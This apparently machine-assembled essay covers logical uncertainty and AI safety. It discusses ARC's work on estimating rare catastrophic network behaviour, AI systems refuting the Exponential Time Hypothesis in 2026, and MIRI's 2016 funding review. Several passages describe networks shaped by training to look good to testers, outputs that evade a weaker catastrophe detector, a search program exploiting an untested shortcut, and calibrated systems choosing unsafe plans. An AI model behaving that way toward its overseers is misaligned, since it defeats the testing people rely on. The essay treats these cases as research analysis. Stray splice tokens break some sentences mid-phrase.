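The Alignment Research Center proposes building the explanation during training. In this version of the principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training and records structure as it forms, taking no more time than training itself, up to a constant factor. If the two took equally long, the total computing time would double. The post describes this as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

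The explanation may be impossible to find if the search starts only after training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could find the explanation by studying them. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use the method, even if the developers could.

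*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, leaves open what form an explanation of a network should take. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules and the learning method, together with a random seed, determines all its weights. In a sense that program explains the network completely, but running it means repeating the whole training process. The post suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. It describes these ideas as half-baked and states that, for finding and using structure, "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

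Real inputs are another obstacle. Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, but no formula describes the requests that users send to a chatbot. Developers cannot deduce how often people ask for help with homework, so they would have to learn this from samples. According to the post, sampling is acceptable here because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to testers, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. Even with the right inputs, the estimate covers only what the catastrophe detector recognises. A network more capable than the detector may produce catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as safe.

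In the available tests on trained language models, methods that don't rely on such explanations have done best. Hilton describes experiments on small models, with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model choosing one particular word as its top prediction for the next word. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model. The best method was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate to account for this. For example, if the event requires a word that normally appears in one input in 1,000, one can include it in half the inputs and count each event found as 1/500 of an event.

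A method based on the models' internal values came second, ahead of plain sampling. It split each internal state into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and considered every combination. It used only the last layer before the output, so it was a weak test of what a full structural explanation could do. Importance sampling also needs some clue about which inputs make the event more likely. There may be no clue if the trigger works like SHA-256, where no efficient search finds an input that produces a given output.

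In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow rapidly. According to the researcher's account, understanding even simple examples of learned structure would be a large step forward for the agenda, and continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

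## The hardness conjecture that AI refuted in October 2026

Complexity theorists study how much computation problems require. They rely on many unproven claims, and some theorists have recorded how strongly they believe them. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of the most widely used of these claims, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so we can now compare some of those recorded beliefs with the truth. Until then, theorists' uncertainty about ETH was logical uncertainty, because the answer followed from definitions they already had.

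### What the hypothesis claimed

ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". For example, "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" is true when a and c are both true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments.

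Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. As Lance Fortnow states it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), ETH holds that there is some constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, the hardest formulas with 1,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT. A 3-SAT algorithm whose time grew as 2 to the power √n would refute ETH but not P ≠ NP.

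The strong version, SETH, concerns formulas with up to k variables in each clause. Williams's slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, give the best known running time as roughly 2 to the power n − n/k. The exponent is about 0.67n when k is 3 but 0.99n when k is 100, which is hardly better than trying every assignment. According to SETH, for any fixed fraction, however small, no algorithm can cut the exponent by that fraction once the clauses are long enough. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

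### The refutation

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted one of its own within about a day. For any fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm counts the assignments that make a formula true. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 raised to the power

constant × n × (log log n) / √(log n).

The fraction (log log n) / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, the exponent therefore falls below c × n when n is large enough, so no c can satisfy ETH.

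An internal research version of Claude found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) without human input. Researchers then worked with it to improve the presentation.

Both companies have a version of the proof in Lean. A proof checker guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the intended claim. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers a mismatch a bigger concern than bugs in Lean. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

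OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are to study the ETH proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

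The algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Every such problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may add many variables. If a problem with 100 items became a formula with 10,000 variables, the 3-SAT algorithm would have to cut its exponent by 99%, from 10,000 to 100, to match a search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities.

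### What theorists had believed

In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) asked what the field should assume about questions that might stay open for decades. It could remain agnostic, but he thought scientists could be too sceptical, and that discarding all evidence short of proof would not bring them closer to the truth. He tended to agree with Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, that other sciences would already have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature.

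Gasarch wrote down his evidence for P ≠ NP about two years before ETH was refuted, and published it afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He notes that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed, but he gives more weight to the fact that such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP.

Failed searches are stronger evidence against a fast algorithm if the searchers were likely to find one that existed. Suppose a theorist starts out 50% sure that a fast algorithm exists. If researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding it by now, their failure lowers the probability to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If they would have had only a 20% chance, the probability falls to 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%. Nobody has a good way to estimate the researchers' chance of success.

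Theorists also treat a bound's neatness as evidence that it is optimal. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes how, in 1976, two researchers independently found a fast method for a common version of the travelling salesman problem that never gives a tour more than 1.5 times the shortest length. Some people thought 1.5 was the best possible, partly because it is a pretty number, and tried to prove it. In 2020 a new algorithm lowered the figure by 10⁻³⁶, which is too little to matter in practice but shows that 1.5 is not optimal.

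Opinion was less settled on SETH than on P ≠ NP. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or in the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how well fast algorithms can approximate hard problems. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either in the near future. SETH was refuted ten years later. The Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true, and OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026.

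Williams correctly believed that SETH was false. His slides call this "the minority opinion" and joke that the chances of anyone proving him wrong in his lifetime are nil, since a proof of SETH would also prove P ≠ NP. He tried several times to refute it and failed, but the attempts led him to other results long before anyone could tell whether he was right. One approach from 2010 worked on a restricted kind of circuit instead, and led him to settle a notorious open problem about what such circuits can compute. Another led to a faster algorithm for shortest paths, on a question that had been open for 40 years.

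In 2018 Williams published numerical estimates in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*. Fortnow discusses three of them in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018):

- 20% that P = NP.
- 80% that NEXP = coNEXP, which Fortnow found hard to believe because every easily described logical truth would then have a short proof.
- 50% that TC⁰ = NC¹, two classes of shallow circuits, the first of which roughly corresponds to neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

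Fortnow considered the first figure "nearly 20% too high". He was answering Williams and Emanuele Viola, the latter of whom had declared that he believed P = NP. Viola argued partly from past surprises in the field. Fortnow objected that this was like expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets had won, and that complexity theory had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s. The refutation of ETH is such a surprise, but it doesn't invalidate his point about selective examples. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

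### What the refutation should do to other beliefs

ETH implies P ≠ NP, so a coherent reasoner must give P ≠ NP at least as high a probability as ETH. Whenever A implies B, learning that A is false changes the probability of B to

P(B given not A) = (P(B) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)).

Suppose someone shares Williams's 80% probability for P ≠ NP and gives ETH a probability of 70%. On learning that ETH is false, this person should lower the probability of P ≠ NP to 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. If they had given ETH only 50%, the new probability would be 60%.

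Fortnow has not reacted like this. He wrote that none of OpenAI's earlier results brought P versus NP closer to a solution, and in November he still expected a solution to require new techniques. His position can be coherent, because the formula applies to someone who learns only that ETH is false, but theorists also know how it was refuted. The algorithm saves so little time that it may be poor evidence for a polynomial-time algorithm, and a reasoner who conditions on the whole proof can reach a different probability.

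The same formula applies to the many results that theorists had derived from ETH. One was that checking every group of k points is essentially the best way to find a clique of k points in a graph. Fortnow points out that such results may still be true, although they no longer have ETH to support them. If a theorist gave ETH a probability of 90% and the clique result 95%, learning only that ETH is false should lower the probability of the clique result to 50%. *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an Institute for Advanced Study talk given while both hypotheses were open, had said that many consequences would follow whether they were true or false.

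### Scoring the forecasts

One can score these beliefs by squared error, as Kosoy and Appel score their estimators. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Williams must have given SETH less than 50%, so his error on it is below 0.25. Anyone who thought SETH more likely true than false has an error above 0.25. Williams's 50% for TC⁰ = NC¹ will score exactly 0.25 whether the equality turns out to be true or false.

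Other forecasts estimated when someone would find a proof. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, recalls that in 2010 *New Scientist* put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at about 50%. That forecast scored 0.25. He also describes a 2012 study in which Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette collected 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. They could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year.

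Lipton compares this with a rule based on age. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random point in its life, t years after it began, the chance that it is settled within another x years is x / (t + x). In late 2019, ETH was 20 years old and P versus NP was 63, counting from a letter of 1956 by the logician Kurt Gödel. For the seven years or so since then, the two rules give these figures:

| Question | Rule | Probability of a solution | Solved? | Squared error |
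|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1% a year | 0.07 | yes | 0.87 |
| ETH | age | 0.26 | yes | 0.55 |
| P versus NP | 1% a year | 0.07 | no | 0.005 |
| P versus NP | age | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |

The average error is 0.44 for the 1% rule and 0.28 for the age rule. Answering 50% both times, which takes no knowledge of mathematics, would have beaten both with an error of 0.25. The rules did this badly mostly because of how the questions were chosen. ETH is in the table because AI refuted it, and the 1% rule would do best on nearly all of the thousands of conjectures that stayed open.

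Gasarch's forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture are also hard to score, because he gave no probabilities. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one within 10 to 20 years, and it took about nine months. He counts that forecast as "right literally but wrong really". If he was 90% sure each time, his average squared error is (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% each time. If he was 70% sure, it is about 0.22, which is better.

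Even with stated probabilities, a few questions provide little evidence about calibration. Suppose a theorist gives 80% to each of five claims and four are true. That result has a 41% chance if such claims are true 80% of the time and a 26% chance if they are true 60% of the time, so it barely favours the higher rate. With 100 independent claims, the share of true ones would have a standard error of about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two rates. But claims in complexity theory are often far from independent. One algorithm refuted both ETH and SETH, so treating them as two outcomes would count the same event twice.

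The rate of discovery can also change abruptly. Hisano and Sornette thought mathematics was too unstable, and their data too limited, for firm conclusions. Matrix multiplication is an example of this instability. The time to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as some power of n, and between 2012 and August 2026 researchers lowered the best known exponent from about 2.3729 to 2.3712. In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, which would have taken about a thousand years at the earlier pace.

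In 2022 Fortnow wrote that the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he failed to imagine that within five years such systems would find the proofs themselves. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he does not expect it to find the techniques for P versus NP on its own.

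### Did a theory of logical uncertainty help?

Searching for a proof requires judgements under logical uncertainty. The mathematician Gowers (2023) describes how someone trying to prove that P implies Q looks for an intermediate statement R, such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates, so the searcher has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. Gowers considers probabilistic judgements essential to both decisions.

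The model that refuted ETH must have made such choices in some form. The 14 million tokens it wrote are about as long as a hundred books, a negligible fraction of the texts it could have written. An alphabet of 50 symbols already allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters. Blind search could not have found the refutation, so something the model had learned guided it towards promising ideas.

Nothing indicates that this guidance came from a formal theory of logical uncertainty. Anthropic credits the discovery to a research model and mentions no such theory. The works it cites include studies of satisfiability, tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The known algorithm for logical induction cannot have contributed, because it is too slow to run even on tiny cases. Anthropic's statement doesn't describe how it trained the model, so the theory may have had an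 indirect influence, but the simplest reading is that the capability came from large-scale training without any contribution from the theory.

Barak pointed out that most programs produce nothing useful if stopped halfway, but he counted gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, among the exceptions. A network can make useful guesses about mathematics long before its training would naturally end. Developers have made use of this without a theory of when to trust the guesses.

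A proof checker makes such a theory less necessary, because it separates good guesses from bad ones after the fact. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, and that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. Suppose a model were 90% confident of success on every problem and succeeded on 10% of them. Its average squared error would be 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, nearly three times the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Yet every proof that passed the checker would be as valid as one from a perfectly calibrated model.

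A count of solved problems therefore doesn't measure how good a model's probabilities are. To measure that, one would have to record the model's probability for each claim before it tried to settle the claim, and include the claims it failed to settle. One would also have to record its probabilities for each claim's negation and consequences, because a model that gives 70% to a conjecture and 60% to its negation is incoherent.

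This matters for questions that no checker can settle in time. A developer who wants to know how often a network will fail catastrophically, or whether a successor system is safe, may have only an AI system's guess. The October 2026 success shows that AI systems can become very good at mathematics without a theory of logical uncertainty. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can rely on such systems' unproved beliefs.

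### An algorithm that saves nothing below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables

OpenAI's bound describes what happens as n grows without limit. Szeider used the paper's parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version in the main text tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. A faster version in an appendix, which achieves the stated bound, does the same for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

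The smaller of these thresholds has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. As Szeider puts it, the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

There are signs of this in the formula for the running time. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction (log log n) / √(log n) equals 4/4 = 1 when n is 65,536. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the bound would guarantee no saving at that size. The fraction falls to 1/2 only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, which is about 10⁷⁷, and is about 0.05 at 2¹³¹⁰⁷². It goes to zero, as the refutation requires, but extremely slowly.

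The new algorithm will not replace practical programs for satisfiability. Most of them use conflict-driven clause learning, which tries an assignment, works out why it fails, and adds a clause that rules out the same mistake later. This method can be slow in the worst case but works well on many formulas that arise in practice. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it. Szeider's thresholds apply only to the two versions he analysed, and the gap between them shows how much a refinement can change the threshold. But even a vast improvement could leave the threshold far beyond any real formula.

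So ETH was false, but people who had treated 3-SAT as hard at every size they would ever encounter were no worse off for it. ETH concerns only what happens in the limit, and the guarantees for logical inductors have the same weakness. A belief about a fixed size would have been useful in practice, for instance that no program shorter than a million bits solves every 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables in under 2⁶⁰ steps. That claim is definitely true or false, and the refutation of ETH provides almost no evidence either way.

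## The 2016 expert review: does alignment need this theory?

AI systems have become good at mathematics without a theory of logical uncertainty, so the case for the theory now rests mainly on safety. Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess that case in 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI.

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months of its work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent should reason and decide. Four dealt with logical uncertainty: the papers on inductive coherence and on learning with unbounded delays, a draft of Kosoy's work on optimal estimators, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for proving statements about its own logic.

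Eight of the twelve reviewers were academics, who mainly judged the quality and novelty of the results. The other four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei (now the head of Anthropic), who also judged whether the research would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy published nine anonymous reviews, which cover three of the papers. No academic reviewed logical induction, MIRI's strongest result, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

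### What the reviewers concluded

Both groups mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the software, which its outside reviewer called an important milestone. After discussing the results with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

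Individual judgements varied a lot. One academic thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of the paper on delays in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and listed several gaps in the published one. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

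Difficulty may be the wrong measure. In an email that Soares attached to his reply, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

Soares had also written down forecasts before the reviews came in. He gave an outside reviewer a 20% chance of rating inductive coherence as good, 8% for the paper on delays and 10% for the software. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence. For example, if a reviewer had an 80% chance of being unimpressed by valuable work and a 95% chance by worthless work, an unimpressed review should lower a 50% belief that the work is valuable only to about 46%. But the same reasoning could excuse almost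 any bad review. The reviewers also praised the software, which Soares had thought unlikely, and this suggests that they were willing to be impressed.

The funder gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. The funder decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It called its doubts about the relevance of the research tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

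A year later, a leading machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very favourably. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, although it was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions. It recommended another $2.65 million over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

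### The argument that alignment is blocked

Soares's reply to the reviewers and the research agenda he wrote with Fallenstein contain an argument that developers can't align advanced AI until someone has a theory of deductively limited reasoners. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will have to reason under heavy deductive limits.
2. Making such a system safe requires understanding, in principle, how it reasons.
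3. No existing theory covers reasoning of this kind.
4. Practical systems will rely on heuristics, and a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method will work badly.

Soares states the conclusion a little more cautiously. He considers a solid understanding of a system's abstract reasoning "fairly indispensable" for making smarter-than-human AI safe enough.

Soares and Fallenstein defend the second premise with an experiment from 2002, in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this trick. Soares and Fallenstein expect smarter systems to find stranger shortcuts, so they think developers need to know why a system should behave well, and not only see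 it do so.

Soares and Fallenstein take their model of such knowledge from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which follows the tree of possible moves to the end of every game and then works backwards to find the best move. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description specifies what a practical chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for general intelligence, and think that without one nobody could justify much confidence in a shortcut.

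### Finding an input that makes a function large

Soares describes the whole AI problem as finding an action that makes a certain function large, which is the broadest version of the first premise. Let f(a) be how good the universe will be if the agent takes action a. Suppose the agent has the code for f and three possible actions, but computing f for any one of them would take a year and the agent must act within an hour. It estimates the values as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and takes the second action. Nothing here is random, and the agent isn't missing any facts. How well it does depends entirely on how well it estimates the output of a program it can't finish running in time.

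Improving these estimates helps the agent whether f measures its users' welfare, a company's profits or the number of paperclips in existence. A theory that improved the estimates would therefore add to capabilities without helping anyone choose a good f. This fits awkwardly with the agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein say they chose problems useful for aligned systems in particular, "as opposed to intelligent systems in general". Better estimates alone would make a misaligned system more dangerous, so the safety benefit has to come from people understanding how a system makes its estimates.

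One could object that real agents are missing plenty of facts. Soares answers that uncertainty about the physical world combines logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail with uncertainty about where in the universe one is. In principle this covers everything, but a program that forecasts oil prices won't deduce them from the laws of physics, and in practice it lacks data. The reduction suggests that a complete theory of logical uncertainty would include ordinary uncertainty as a special case, but it doesn't show that logical uncertainty is what limits real systems or makes them unsafe.

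### The objection from heuristics

The reviewers hardly disputed that advanced AI will face deductive limits, and one of the advisers gave a reason to care about them. A system that meets inputs unlike its training data may be using the wrong kind of model, and the size of the resulting errors is hard to estimate. Developers could give the system a very flexible family of models, such as all programs up to some length, in the hope that one of them is correct. Errors would still arise from uncertainty about which program is correct and from the lack of time to run them all. The lack of time is a matter of logical uncertainty, and the adviser thought it might be easier to handle than a wrong model. But the adviser doubted that any family, however large, was sure to contain a correct model, and preferred to build systems that could tolerate a wrong one.

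The fourth premise is Soares's answer to another adviser, who expected practical systems to be heuristic reasoners and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic were relevant to them. The decision problems that MIRI's researchers study provide some evidence for each side. Agents that search for proofs and agents that rely on a logical inductor's conditional prices can both end up taking $5 instead of $10, so at least one failure carries over from proofs to probabilities. But an ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to cross the bridge in the troll bridge problem, where agents that rely more on logic fail.

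The premise applies only to heuristics that approximate an unworkable method. A trained neural network may not approximate any method theorists have written down, so the premise may not apply to it.

Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, raised a related objection in 2017. The best-known complete descriptions of an ideal reasoner are Solomonoff induction and its extension to an agent that acts, AIXI. Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker argument for the research.

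Soares had a different precedent in mind, probability theory. Few practical systems carry out exact Bayesian calculations, but engineers use probability theory to design them and to work out why they succeed or fail. He expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

### Could calibration be enough?

The second premise, that safety requires understanding in principle, drew the most serious objections. According to the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence*, a system that misses whole classes of patterns can still be safe if it is well calibrated. Developers can test calibration without a general theory of reasoning, at least on questions whose answers they can find out.

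But calibration holds on average, so it doesn't guarantee that the particular plan an agent chooses is as likely to be safe as its rating suggests. Suppose a system rates 10,000 plans as 99% likely to be safe, and exactly 100 of them are unsafe, so its ratings are perfectly calibrated. Cutting corners often raises a plan's predicted reward, so the unsafe plans may have the highest predicted rewards. In that case, if the system picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will pick an unsafe one.

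A similar effect makes Q-learning overestimate the value of actions, and double Q-learning, which the adviser considers a model of good research, reduces it. So the example of the plans weakens the claim that calibration is enough, but it also supports the adviser's view that ordinary machine learning research can deal with such faults.

The same adviser suggested studying coherence in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo estimates the chance of winning from each position. If a player can move from position A to position B, and B is a win for that player, then A is a win too. So if AlphaGo gives the player an 80% chance in B but only 60% in A, its estimates are inconsistent. Researchers could look for thousands of such pairs and see whether they become rarer as the program gets more computing time. The adviser was fairly certain that this would lead to stronger results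 than inductive coherence.

Go is an unusually easy case, however, because its rules are fixed and every game ends with a winner, so researchers can eventually check the estimates. They can't confirm a claim such as "this successor will never remove the safeguard" in the same way, because there is no endpoint at which to check it. Soares did not dispute the value of research on existing systems, but thought other people would do it anyway.

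### Systems that nobody understands

An adviser who reviewed the proof software raised a more pessimistic objection. Based on the recent history of AI, the adviser thought that developers would probably train systems to reason well without understanding how they do it, and that whether those systems are reliable would be "ultimately an empirical question". In that case, developers couldn't apply a theory of good reasoning to the systems, because they wouldn't know how the systems reason.

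Soares agreed that this would probably happen. But the objection doesn't contradict the second premise, because safety may require an understanding that nobody is going to have. To reject the premise, one needs some other way to make such systems safe.

Dewey thought there probably was one. Developers could train a system directly on examples of human reasoning, or on people's approval of its reasoning, so that it learned to think in steps that people endorse. It could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would have approved. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, act more cautiously in them and consult people more often. Dewey thought there was roughly a 75% chance that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's, but he conceded that his arguments were loose and that a theory of logical uncertainty might still be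 needed to make learned reasoning reliable.

He estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account. He still wanted some of the work to continue, since few others would fund it, and thought MIRI was about the right size at the time.

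Part of his evidence was that the theory had won few strong supporters among AI researchers. He acknowledged that MIRI's work on decision theory had also won fewer supporters among philosophers than he would have expected, even though he was fairly sure it was a significant step forward. He attributed the philosophers' limited support to poor communication and social dynamics. He didn't apply this explanation to the work on reasoning, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and his advisers had studied the question in depth.

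### How hard is alignment?

Very little of this dispute is about mathematics. When one academic wrote that the paper on delays "add[s] very little to what is already known", Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of that review. Mathematics can most directly settle the third premise, that no theory exists, and logical induction weakened that premise within months. Logical induction is a theory of limited reasoners, but it guarantees nothing about any particular day.

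Soares thought the real disagreement was over two other points. He thought it would be much harder than the advisers did to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could more easily change what kind of advanced AI people build first than they did.

The value of the research depends heavily on how dangerous advanced AI would be without the theory. Suppose two people agree that researchers have a 10% chance of finishing the theory in time and removing the danger with it. One thinks advanced AI built without the theory has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the other thinks the chance is 90%. By the first person's estimate, the research lowers the risk by half a percentage point. By the second's, it lowers the risk by nine points, which would justify a large effort even though the research will probably fail. The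 two could therefore disagree about funding the research even if they agreed about all the theorems and reviewers' comments.

In his response to Dewey, Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision seemed small at the time, but it has caused security holes ever since. Soares didn't think every serious flaw would cause a disaster. He thought a careful team was more likely to find that its system didn't work, or to see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

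This makes his position harder to test. If developers noticed that a system was misaligned and decided not to release it, that would fit both his view and the view that testing works.

### Has deep learning changed the case?

Ten years after the review, the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so people have to plan for the scenario in which the advisers expected the theory to be least useful. MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, while praising the team's work. One employee, giving a personal view in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still considered the team "a slam dunk at the time".

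Some people in the field now doubt that logical uncertainty is the right problem to work on. In November 2025 Cole Wyeth, a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo, argued that the old case for it assumed an AI that started as a readable program, improved its own code, and had to trust a successor whose computations it had designed but couldn't predict. In his view, an AI building its successor today would more likely train a new neural network, and so face the same alignment problem that human developers already face. If people can align the first such AI that is smarter than they are, it should be able to align the next one by similar means. Wyeth stressed that his argument doesn't help people align that first AI.

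Wyeth also argued that uncertainty about a neural network works much like ordinary scientific uncertainty. A neuroscientist who has a complete recording of someone's brain activity, but only has time to analyse a rough summary of it, is in much the same position as if her instruments had recorded only the summary. Similarly, developers have enough computing power to run a network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will meet.

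This works for behaviour that shows up in tests, but less well for catastrophes too rare for sampling to find. Developers would have to work out how often these would happen from the network's weights, and what the weights imply is a logical question.

Wyeth's second reason for not working directly on logical uncertainty was that the general problem seemed about as hard as the major open problems of complexity theory. Less than a year later, AI systems settled several of those problems, so the comparison is now less discouraging, although P versus NP remains open.

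Even so, Wyeth did not give up on agent foundations. Engineering methods had not made even current models robust, since people could still trick them into ignoring their safety training. Wyeth concluded that safe superintelligence would need much deeper ideas.

Wyeth and two commenters on *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026) disagree about what those ideas might look like. Wyeth sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of limited reasoners. Agency may be more like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of mechanisms. One commenter replied that flaws in a theory usually mean that a better one has yet to be found, as they did in physics before Einstein. Another added that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. Wyeth answered that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but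 that this doesn't show one exists. Logical inductors come close to meeting the condition for beliefs, since their prices are coherent in the limit, but they are hardly a theory of how limited agents should act.

Wyeth also doubts that such a theory would be enough for safety, because even an agent built on well-understood principles tends to become hard to understand as it runs and learns. Wyeth compares AI safety to landing people on the moon, where engineers had a definite goal and worked through the obstacles one by one. The second commenter thought the field had only got as far as the rocket equation, the basic formula relating a rocket's fuel to its change in speed.

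Critics outside the field want a different kind of evidence. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair argues that the field is not really science, in which theories have to match observations, or mathematics, in which theorems need not describe anything real. One commenter objected that researchers need experiments to find out whether a framework describes anything at all. A defender of the research wrote that it aimed for a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A critic replied by asking to see some of those predictions, and had come to doubt the idealised models because the field had persistently failed to connect them to real systems.

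Dewey asked for much the same thing in 2017, when he said that attempts to apply such a theory to real AI systems were most likely to make him more confident in it. The Alignment Research Center's estimates for random neural networks come closest so far, though they came from a different theory than MIRI's. Nobody has yet produced a comparable result for a trained network.

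## Whether to publish: how the theory could speed or slow AI development

Anyone building AI could use a better theory of limited reasoning, including developers who take little care over safety. MIRI worried about this before it released *Logical Induction* in 2016. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result "wasn't dangerous" first, although it contained only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier idea about how agents should choose.

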